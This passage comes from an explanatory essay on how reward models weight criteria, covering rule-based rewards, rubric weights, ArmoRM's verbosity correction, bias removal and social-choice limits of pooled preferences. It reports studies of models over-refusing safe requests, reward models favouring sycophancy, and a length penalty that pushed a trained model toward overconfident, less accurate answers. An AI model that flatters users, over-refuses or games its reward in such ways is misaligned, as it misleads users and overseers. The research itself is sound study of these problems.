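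That reward model also still determines the reward for everything the propositions leave out. None of the 21 propositions concerns agreement with a user's opinions, so if the people who compared responses for helpfulness favored agreement, agreement raises the total reward too. But training on the helpfulness comparisons alone also made a model safer, which Mu and colleagues suspect is because the comparisons reward politeness.

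The fit also gives weights to propositions that belong to none of the five classes, including eight of the 13 propositions for requests the assistant should answer. One of the eight is a statement of inability to comply, which ought to lose reward when the request is safe. But the eight also include apologies and encouragement to seek professional help, whose weights depend on which synthetic responses they appear in. If the bad examples are mostly refusals that begin with an apology, the fit may penalise apologies. A model that apologised for a misunderstanding and then answered the question fully would then lose reward, even though nobody had decided that it should.

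The class scores overlap with the propositions because they are computed from them. The researchers multiply the scores of a class's propositions, so that 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 give 0.77, and then rescale the five class scores to sum to 1. A response with disallowed content scores high on both the proposition and the class of that name, so the fit can put the penalty on either.

Because the rescaling makes every response's class scores sum to 1, adding the same number to all five class weights raises every total equally and changes no ranking. No amount of data could distinguish the original weights from the shifted ones.

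Mu and colleagues use weight decay, in effect a penalty on squared weights, which chooses between such solutions by favouring an even split. In the malware example, it prefers two weights of 1.21 to a weight of 2.4 on refusing and none on disallowed content, though both bring the loss to zero. The fitted numbers are thus partly a product of the penalty, and anyone who read them as the policy's priorities could be badly misled. (The paper lists the features in each fit but does not print their weights.)

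Finally, the researchers fit the weights to the graders' scores on data that the graders helped select. After a model wrote a response, the researchers used the same propositions, along with other filters, to check it for the intended traits, and generated another if it failed. If the grader mistakes a polite lecture for a neutral refusal, the lecture can pass as an ideal response. The grader will then score it as ideal during the fit, so the mistake will not show up in the low error rate.

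The main automated tests of the trained models also use these propositions, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge, so they had members of the team judge responses without knowing which model had written them. The rule-based model avoided unsafe responses 97.3% of the time and over-refusals 97.0% of the time, compared with 100% and 84.7% for the model trained on human safety data. This is good evidence that the method's success does not depend on its own graders, though the judges were researchers on the project.

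A later method allows more preferences from outside the written principles to affect the weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits weights to rankings by language models that follow a constitution, a written statement of principles. Each ranking is again an overall verdict, so it can reflect preferences that the constitution doesn't contain. The method uses 89 of the paper's 329 criteria, since many of the others describe behaviour that rarely occurs in the experiments, which leaves little evidence for setting their weights. For two of the three models tested, the resulting reward agreed with established reward models about as often as those agreed with one another. This agreement is reassuring only if the established models don't share the preferences that the constitution was supposed to replace.

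### Fitted weights against hand-set ones

Since the policy already ranks the responses, a developer could set the weights by hand instead of fitting them. Mu and colleagues tried this on medium-sized models. They gave the ideal class a weight of 1, acceptable style 1/3, unacceptable and illogical responses −1/3 each, and disallowed content −1. They also tried the same weights multiplied by ten.

The table in the paper's appendix seems to have its headings for safety and over-refusal swapped. As printed, the model trained on human safety data almost never over-refuses but is often unsafe, which is the reverse of the paper's text. The figures below follow the text, but the swap is not certain, because one remark about a model trained on outdated data fits the printed headings better. The F1 score, which combines safety and avoiding over-refusal, is the same either way.

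| Reward used in training | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.9 |

The fitted weights score about one point higher on F1, which could easily be noise, since each score has a standard error of 0.8 or 0.9. The differences in behaviour are clearer. With the hand-set weights multiplied by ten, the model was safer than with the fitted weights but refused more safe requests, both by about three standard errors. A developer who worried more about unsafe answers might reasonably prefer the scaled hand-set weights.

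The overall scale of the rule weights determines how often the rules outweigh the helpfulness score, because that score is not multiplied along with them. If the weighted sum were used alone, it would rank responses the same way at any scale. With the original hand-set weights, an ideal refusal scores only two thirds of a point higher than one with a flaw of style. The helpfulness model probably gave longer refusals with explanations a larger advantage than that, since training on helpfulness alone never produced the ideal style. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raises the ideal refusal's advantage to 6.7 points, and the share of refusals in the ideal style rises from 2.9% to 67.5%.

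A large scale does harm on safe requests, where the helpfulness model's scores are useful and the rules can outweigh them. In another experiment, the researchers removed the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and kept only the rules. The share of safe requests answered fell from 93.7% to 91.3%, which is consistent with this harm, though a difference that small could be chance.

The comparison is also a little unfair to hand-set weights. They covered only the five classes, while the fit could use every proposition, and they were the same for all three kinds of request. The researchers report results for multipliers of one and ten, and a multiplier in between might have matched the fit. A third row of hand-set results, labelled "FixedOpt", has a lower F1 of 89.5, but the paper doesn't explain how its weights were chosen. The written ranking seems to account for most of the performance,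 and the fit mainly saved the researchers from searching for the right scale.

### Do experts' weights match what is essential?

Those hand-set weights were a quick alternative, whereas the experts who write rubrics for current benchmarks choose a weight for each criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 such rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers checked whether criteria with more "essential" votes had larger weights.

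On average, the rank correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, it was negative, so the experts tended to give more weight to criteria that fewer panellists called essential. (In the other 12, every criterion received the same number of votes.)

These results are weak evidence against the experts, because the panel consisted of five characters played by GPT-5.5, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task on emergency heart care. When a rubric's author disagrees with the panel, the author may well be right. Five yes-or-no votes are also a coarse measure of importance. In a rubric of a dozen criteria, a rank correlation varies by about 0.3 by chance. If the true correlation were 0.195 in every such rubric, about a quarter would still come out negative, slightly more than the 10 in 48 observed.

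In the same study, however, an average of 83.5% of a rubric's total weight went to criteria that most of the panel considered essential. So the experts mostly agreed with the panel about which criteria were essential, but agreed less about how to rank them.

Aich and colleagues also calculate that a response that fails one essential criterion and meets all the others can keep 95% of the score, on average across each rubric's worst case. With a dozen equally weighted criteria it would keep 92%, so the high score comes mostly from adding up many criteria rather than from the experts' choice of weights. If failing one criterion should make a response fail, the rubric needs an explicit rule or a very large weight for that criterion.

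### Weights chosen by a language model

A language model can also judge the importance of criteria, as in the pairwise method of Yang and colleagues. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a criterion counts as more important only if the model picks it both times. The method then sets a fixed ratio between the more important criterion and the other, say two to one, and computes the weights that best fit all the ratios. With a ratio of two, if the first of three criteria beats the other two and the second beats the third, the weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

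On six benchmarks, these weights agreed with the preferred response more often than equal weights did. The largest gain Yang and colleagues report, 5.79%, is a relative increase in accuracy from 72.0% to 76.2%, or about four percentage points. The average gain over all six was 2.6 points. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the ratio and another setting separately for each benchmark.

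Asking the model to write down all the weights at once improved on equal weights by only 0.2 points on average. Another method ignored importance and gave less weight to criteria whose verdicts were correlated. It gained 1.7 points, about two thirds of what the importance weights gained. Much of the problem with equal weights in these rubrics may therefore be that they count the same thing several times.

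Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with each set of weights, and every model did better on all five measures with the importance weights than with equal weights. However, GPT-4.1 both chose the importance weights and judged the trained models' answers, so its judgments may have favored answers that fit the weights it had chosen.

Similar gains appear in older work on safety. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored responses on ten safety rules and compared ways of weighting them. Accuracy in identifying the preferred response was 84.2% with random weights, 85.5% with equal weights, and 86.0% with weights from a trained network. The most accurate method, at 88.5%, gave less weight to rules whose scores were spread more evenly over the scale, because such scores tended to predict the preferred response poorly. About three quarters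 of its advantage over equal weights came from one of the five tasks. The method would give the most weight to a rule that scored every response the same, though the researchers think this is unlikely in practice.

Random and trained weights score within two points of each other, much as Dawes would have predicted. But these studies also measure success by agreement with labels, which mean different things in different benchmarks. In JudgeBench, one of the six benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, the preferred response is the factually or logically correct one, so the 2.1-point gain there reflects better judgments of correctness. In ResearchQA, the labels are people's preferences. If those people liked flattery, weights that a committee had set to ignore flattery would score worse than fitted weights that rewarded it. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether their models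 followed the policy, which is the fairer test of weights meant to implement a policy.

### When the right weights do worse

Fan and colleagues compare equal, official and fitted weights by how well they reproduce a correct order of responses, not by how well they agree with preferences. In their main experiments, the correct order depends on how many criteria each response truly meets. In the comparison of weights, it comes from the benchmark's official weights, which give three points for a hard criterion and one for a soft one. The official weights are right by definition, but with a judge model's scores they still did worse than equal weights in four of the ten settings.

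The published percentages imply that the test had about 520 groups of responses, so each of those four losses is a difference of two to five groups and could be due to chance. Still, the official weights should have had a clear advantage, and they had little or none, probably because the judge made errors. If the judge is less reliable on hard criteria, tripling the weight of those criteria also triples the effect of the judge's mistakes on them.

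The fitted weights came from a small network with 609 parameters, which took as input the judge's scores for all responses to a prompt and whether each criterion was hard or soft. The fitted weights beat equal weights by 1.4 points on average. The largest gain, from 56.8% to 62.0%, came when the stronger judge gave yes-or-no verdicts. The network could learn both which scores were reliable and which criteria mattered for the benchmark, and its weights combine the two.

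*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) distinguishes how much a criterion should count, which is given by its points in the rubric, from how well its verdict separates better responses from worse ones. A developer could keep two numbers for each criterion, an importance that people set and a correction for the judge that a fit estimates from labelled examples. Otherwise, a criterion can get a large weight just because it is easy to check, and readers of the table will think it is important.

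## ArmoRM: correcting unwanted weights after the fit

A developer who finds an unwanted weight can remove it, which is the main reply to the worry that fitted weights bring biases back. It is a good reply if the removal works. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, is an example. Its designers noticed that most of its scores rose with verbosity, and they subtracted that effect by hand.

### Nineteen objectives and a gating network

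In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM on ratings of single responses as well as comparisons. They gathered 19 kinds of rating, which they call objectives, from eight data sets and rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1. The objectives include correctness, honesty, safety, code readability and verbosity.

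ArmoRM replaces the last layer of an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B and leaves the rest unchanged. The unchanged layers turn a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers f(x, y). The new layer predicts each rating as a weighted sum of those numbers, rᵢ(x, y) = vᵢ · f(x, y), and linear regression on the recorded ratings gives the weights vᵢ.

A second, smaller network reads only the prompt and outputs 19 further weights, none of them negative, which sum to 1. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when it asks for help with maths. The total score is

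R(x, y) = g₁(x) r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉(x, y)

where gᵢ(x) is the weight on objective i for this prompt and r′ᵢ is the predicted rating after the correction for verbosity. This gating network learns from about a million comparisons in ten data sets. It uses the logistic model, P(A ≻ B) = σ(β(R(x, A) − R(x, B))), where the fitted number β sets the overall scale that weights summing to 1 can't express.

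### Subtracting verbosity

The correction is one line:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating had zero rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. They had to correct for verbosity by hand because the gating weights can't be negative. If nearly every objective rises with verbosity, so does nearly every sum of them with nonnegative weights.

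Suppose the ratings for helpfulness and verbosity are equally spread out and correlate at 0.6. If we use ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, λ is 0.6. Response A scores 0.80 on helpfulness and 0.90 on verbosity, and response B scores 0.70 and 0.50. The corrected helpfulness ratings are 0.26 for A and 0.40 for B, so B now leads. The formula applies the same correction whether A was padded or was long because the question needed a long answer, but the result is right only in the first case.

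ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, which was high for 2024. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3, and the model ArmoRM was built from scored 83.6. Most of the gain over that base model came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a version without the verbosity correction, so how much the correction contributed is unknown.

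### Where values enter

The ratings already reflect the raters' values. About 200 annotators in the United States rated one of the data sets, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Several of the 19 objectives, such as UltraFeedback's overall score, are holistic judgments. If raters overlooked errors in confident answers, as Hosking's crowdworkers did, changing the gating weights will not recover the missed errors.

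The comparisons that train the gating network also bring in other unwanted preferences. They include HH-RLHF, where people tended to choose the response that agreed with the user. None of ArmoRM's 19 objectives measures agreement, so there is no agreement weight to find and remove, but the gating network can still learn the preference by giving more weight to objectives that correlate with agreement. The network that ArmoRM kept from the older reward model was also trained on comparisons.

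Treating verbosity as the bias to remove is also a decision. Most people would probably agree with it, but it doesn't follow from the data. The same formula would remove a correlation with truthfulness just as easily.

The order of the steps also matters. The designers subtracted verbosity before training the gating network. An objective can have zero correlation with verbosity across all of UltraFeedback and still correlate with it positively on some prompts and negatively on others. The gating network's weights depend on the prompt, so if the comparisons favour long answers, it can learn to give an objective more weight on the prompts where longer answers still score higher on that objective. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened.

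### Can anyone audit weights that change with the prompt?

ArmoRM's gating network has about six million parameters and produces different weights for every prompt, so a committee can't read them in a single table as it could with 19 fixed weights.

For a single prompt, the arithmetic is still exact, but the objective with the largest weight may not decide which response wins. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.50 and truthfulness 0.05. Response B leads by 0.02 on helpfulness, which adds 0.010 to its total. Response A leads by 0.40 on truthfulness, which adds 0.020 to its total, so A wins even though truthfulness has a tenth of the weight of helpfulness.

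*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a reward model made of several learned scorers, called experts, and a network that weights them by prompt. Without subject labels, the model learned to send a science question mainly to one expert and a humanities question mainly to another. A developer can see from these weights which questions an expert handles, but not what it rewards in the answers.

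In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), a different team from ArmoRM's, measured how much that omission matters. They trained a model with 20 experts on Reddit comparisons and looked for the examples that best represented each expert. When they picked examples by prompt weight, the expert and the full model preferred the same response 77.9% of the time. When they multiplied the weight by the difference between the expert's two scores, as in the truthfulness example, agreement rose to 93.4%.

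Part of that advantage is built in, since an expert that contributes a lot to a total will usually favor the model's choice. Removing the expert reversed that choice in only about 8% of the examples, however the researchers picked the examples, so most decisions did not depend on any one expert.

ArmoRM's objectives have names, which makes it easier to read in one respect, but the names don't show how the model arrives at a truthfulness rating. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined the network inside ArmoRM and found that the components that seemed to contribute most to a score were not the ones that changed it most when their activity was swapped between responses. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.03, though from only three pairs of responses.

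So a developer can break down any one ArmoRM score, but has to check many prompts to learn how the model sets weights in general. An unwanted weight could easily appear on a kind of prompt that nobody tried.

### Editing the responses instead

Another approach is to edit a response and see whether its score changes. This tests the ratings and the weights together. As in the constructed example, it also separates a property from whatever usually accompanies it.

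Language models can make the edits cheaply, but they change more than they should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model scored one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of the opening letter, which is zero. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

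Rewriting twice cancels a side effect only if the rewriter produces it equally in both directions and the reward model responds to it in the same way whether or not the property is present. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of the time, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of averages suggested. One model designed to remove length bias had improved less than it appeared to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

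Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same method to compare models with people. For each of five properties (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), they took 100 questions and made a pair of answers to each, one with much more of the property than the other. Three people, four reward models and three judge models judged each pair, though the models are all now out of date.

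The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer one higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five properties, they disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for structure, because people liked lists too.

The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, the structured response won 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance given how often the models disagreed with people about jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data.

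The edits can change more than the attribute they target. In the length example, the longer answer about exercise adds advice on how many minutes to do each day and a claim about stress hormones. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel this difference, because lengthening an answer adds such claims and shortening it removes them. A person may prefer the longer answer for its advice, but the experiment would count this as a preference for length.

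### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took comparisons in which neither response showed a given property and had GPT-4o add it to the losing response. They trained the reward models further on these comparisons, with the edited response still marked as the loser, and mixed in ordinary comparisons to keep the data varied. The models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed.

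| Property | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

With 100 pairs per property, the last three changes could be due to chance. But I would expect this design to overcorrect, because the property appears only in the loser of every new pair. A fit that matches the averages will therefore push the property's weight down, and below zero if there are enough such pairs. Before retraining, the reward models already favoured structure about as often as people did, and favoured sycophancy less often than people did.

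Whether retraining improved the sycophancy result also depends on the target. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues treat that rate as the target. Retraining moved the reward models further below it, which is a failure by that standard but an improvement for a developer who wants no flattery. Comparing a model with people can reveal a bias that the model added, but not a human bias that it learned accurately.

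### Biases that don't separate

Some biases are much easier to remove than others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard. To remove a preference for confident wording, they averaged a model's internal activations separately over hedged answers and direct answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then subtracted the component along that direction from each response's activations.

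This worked fairly well for length, hedging and the position of an answer, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. Fein and colleagues also found that earlier attempts to remove length bias had overcorrected. Several newer reward models penalised long correct answers to maths questions and sometimes preferred short wrong ones.

Sycophancy was hard to correct. The researchers chose questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction for agreement reduced this but also had harmful effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. That fits the earlier finding that much of people's preference for agreement is justified. Setting a single weight on agreement to zero would cause the same problems.

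### When one bias replaces another

Even a clean removal can have effects elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Accuracy, open trivia questions | Accuracy, multiple choice |
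|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as redirected optimisation. Hedging adds words, and reward models give hedged answers lower scores, so dropping the hedges shortens an answer and raises its score.

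The experiment is good evidence that the penalty did harm, since the models trained without it stayed as accurate as before. It is weaker evidence that optimisation moved to confidence in particular, because confidence rose by only 0.04 and most of the growing gap between confidence and accuracy came from the fall in accuracy. The size of that fall is uncertain (the 95% interval for the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52). Sycophancy did not change significantly.

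A small calculation shows how substitution can happen. Suppose a reward gives length and confidence a weight of 0.3 each, and a developer sets the weight on length to zero. Suppose also that both properties are normally distributed in the model's drafts, with a standard deviation of 1. Under the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues assume, with β = 1, each property shifts by its own weight plus the other's weight times the correlation between the two properties.

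| Correlation in the drafts | Shift in length, before and after the correction | Shift in confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.45, then 0.15 | 0.45, then 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.15, then −0.15 | 0.15, then 0.30 |

The correction reduces both biases in the first row, but in the second, where long drafts are the hedged ones, it doubles the shift toward confidence. The two rows use the same reward and correction and differ only in the model that writes the drafts, so any test on a fixed set of responses gives the same result for both.

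Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which the same correction looks identical on fixed test data, even to a tester who knows the true value of every response. Training succeeds cleanly for one model, succeeds but strengthens a different bias in another, and makes the other two worse.

They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison on AlpacaEval, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before. ArmoRM's correction also targets a correlation across a whole data set, and its published results are on RewardBench, a fixed set of responses,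 so they can't show whether the correction still works under optimisation.

### How far the reply holds

The reply holds for biases that a developer can name, measure and separate from what the developer wants to keep. Length comes closest to meeting these conditions because anyone can count tokens, but even there several corrections went too far. Developers can also name agreement with the user as a bias, but to measure the unwanted part they have to know when the user is wrong. They can't correct a preference that nobody has thought of, so it stays in the weights.

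Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found none that measured enough to rule out substitution. To check a correction, they recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different starting models, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses as well as their correctness.

Nadaf's probes of ArmoRM give a tentative reason to do this. Length made almost no difference to the scores, but the more confident version of a response scored higher. He used three pairs for length and two for confidence, far too few to establish either result. A proper test would be cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

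## Fitting one set of weights to people who disagree

Most preference data sets pool the choices of many people, and the usual fit returns a single set of weights for all of them. If those people want different things, it isn't clear whose values the weights represent.

### Two groups of raters

Suppose one group of raters gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 and warmth a weight of 0.5, and a second group does the reverse. As in the constructed example, the differences in accuracy and warmth between paired responses are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and here they are also uncorrelated. Nobody records which group made which choice. The table shows the weights the logistic model learns from a large number of choices, and how often the fitted score ranks a pair the same way as each group's own weights.

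| Accuracy group's share of raters | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | Agrees with accuracy group | Agrees with warmth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 85% | 85% |
| 70% | 1.11 | 0.74 | 92% | 79% |

An analyst who read the first row would conclude that people care equally about accuracy and warmth, but none of these raters do. Nobody's values have changed in the second row, but accuracy gets 1.5 times the weight of warmth because the analyst recruited a different mix of people.

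The fit can predict the pooled choices well and still serve one group badly. Suppose response A leads by one standard deviation on accuracy and response B leads by one on warmth. The accuracy group picks A 73% of the time and the warmth group picks it 27% of the time, so with a 70:30 mix of the two groups, A wins 59% of the votes. The fitted weights also give A a 59% chance. But if a developer uses those weights to choose between the two responses, A wins every time, including for users who share the warmth group's values.

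In this model, a group's influence on the fit depends on its size and is also proportional to its own weights multiplied by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the group picks response A. That average is largest when many choices are close calls. If the warmth group kept its values but chose twice as erratically, its weights would halve, and fitting a 50:50 pool would give accuracy about 1.25 times the weight of warmth.

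The fitted weights also depend on the mix of response pairs. Suppose the 50:50 raters see pairs that differ three times as much in accuracy, perhaps because a strong model wrote one response and a weak model the other. The fit then gives weights of 0.72 for accuracy and 0.95 for warmth, in the original units. Large accuracy gaps leave the accuracy group with few close choices, so its influence on the weights falls by about half, while the warmth group's falls by only 15%.

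### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity. They study a fit that can give each response its own score, unrestricted by a weighted sum. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

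In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that, at the best fit, a response that wins more often on average has a higher score. This holds because each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one at the best fit, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The equality is the matching condition from the constructed example, applied to responses instead of atomic judgments.

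*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If a colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though three of the five people rank blue first.

That may be a reasonable result, because nobody puts red last and two people put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and report the standard criticism that it favours bland responses over ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents. The result's dependence on green is harder to defend. Green is nobody's favourite, yet removing it from the data makes blue beat red by 3 to 2. If blue's three supporters falsely claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points to green's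 5 and red's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators in preference learning have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

Even cleaning the data can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. In the colour example, blue would then win, because it beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2.

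More data of the same kind doesn't stop the fit from depending on which responses appear in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equally large groups disagree about two responses. Raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited comparisons. The first two are almost tied, so a small change in the data is enough to reverse them.

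In another of their examples, one group strongly wants long summaries, a second strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. The fit ranks medium first, although medium has a lower average value to the three groups than either long or short. Medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other lengths, but a developer who always picks the top-scoring option would still give everyone medium summaries.

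Comparisons also lose information about how much something matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% find the information a minor nuisance and 20% badly need it, the vote goes 80 to 20 against including it, just as it would if the 20% barely cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each response from such votes, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who choose with some randomness.

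Hidden context can include the instructions that raters received. In HH-RLHF, some raters judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of that range, which penalises responses that the two kinds of rater would disagree about. This reduced the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

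### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, a fit with unrestricted scores gives the preferred response the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a weighted sum can violate this unanimity condition.

In their model, each response is a list of numbers, which could be its scores on the atomic judgments. Each person ranks the responses by a weighted sum with personal weights. The fit takes in everyone's rankings and returns one set of weights. Ge and colleagues ask whether it meets two requirements from voting theory:

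- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone ranks response A above response B, the fitted score does too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the fit returns it.

They prove that any fit can violate both if it minimises a convex loss that never decreases as the less preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, and that is not already at its lowest when the two scores tie. The logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions. So does the hinge loss that OpenAI used for its rule-based rewards, though in that case a single policy supplied all the rankings.

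The proof builds a case in which the fit goes wrong. In a numerical version, 60% of people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 2. The other 40% dislike detail, giving it a weight of −1, and are indifferent to warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Score for the majority | Score for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
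| Copy of a | 1.99 | 1 | 3.99 | −1.99 |
| Copy of b | 0.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −0.99 |
| Copy of c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With only a, b and c to compare, the majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The logistic fit gives them evenly spaced scores of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The only weights that produce those scores are 0.27 on detail and 0 on warmth.

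We now add the copies, each with slightly less detail than its original. The copy of c is also slightly warmer. Both groups prefer that copy to c, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its brevity. This is the only one of the 15 pairs on which everyone agrees.

The new fit gives detail a weight of about 0.26 and warmth about 0.01. The copy of c therefore scores about 0.0025 *below* c, which reverses a unanimous preference. The fit also breaks the second requirement, because weights of 1 and 2 would have produced the majority's ranking. (The majority weights printed in the original proof don't give the ranking it needs, but others do, so the theorem stands.)

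The fit makes this mistake because c and its copy are so similar. With weights of ordinary size, the model gives each of them nearly a 50% chance of winning, whichever scores higher. Predicting the unanimous vote well would take enormous weights, which would ruin the predictions for the pairs that split 60 to 40. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences.

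In the accuracy and warmth example, the fitted weights were a mixture of the two groups' weights, so any preference the groups shared survived. Here they are not a mixture, because any mixture that puts a positive weight on detail puts at least twice as much on warmth, and the fit puts almost none on warmth. Pooled weights can therefore contradict a preference that everyone shares, which is worse than describing nobody.

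Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit can still overrule a unanimous preference when the reward is a more flexible formula, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of any fixed width. They also suggest treating written principles as the voters. A response could then earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### A rule based on majorities

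Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses that a majority ranks below it. The rule fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could put first without reversing any unanimous preference, and each later place is filled the same way. The rule meets both requirements. It also puts a response first if most people do, and a response in first place stays there if someone moves it up their own ranking.

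To apply the rule, a developer needs to know, for every pair of responses, which one the majority prefers and whether everyone agrees. Preference data sets contain only a small fraction of those comparisons, so the developer would have to estimate the rest. The calculation may require solving a number of optimisation problems that grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule also assumes that each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum.

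The larger drawback of pairwise majority consistency is its effect on minorities. If 51% of the raters in the accuracy and warmth example belonged to the accuracy group, it would require that group's ranking on every pair, and if that share fell to 49%, it would require the warmth group's. The logistic fit would barely change between the two cases. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt, for the same reason, that this requirement is desirable here, and it does seem much less compelling than respect for unanimity.

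### Reducing the violations

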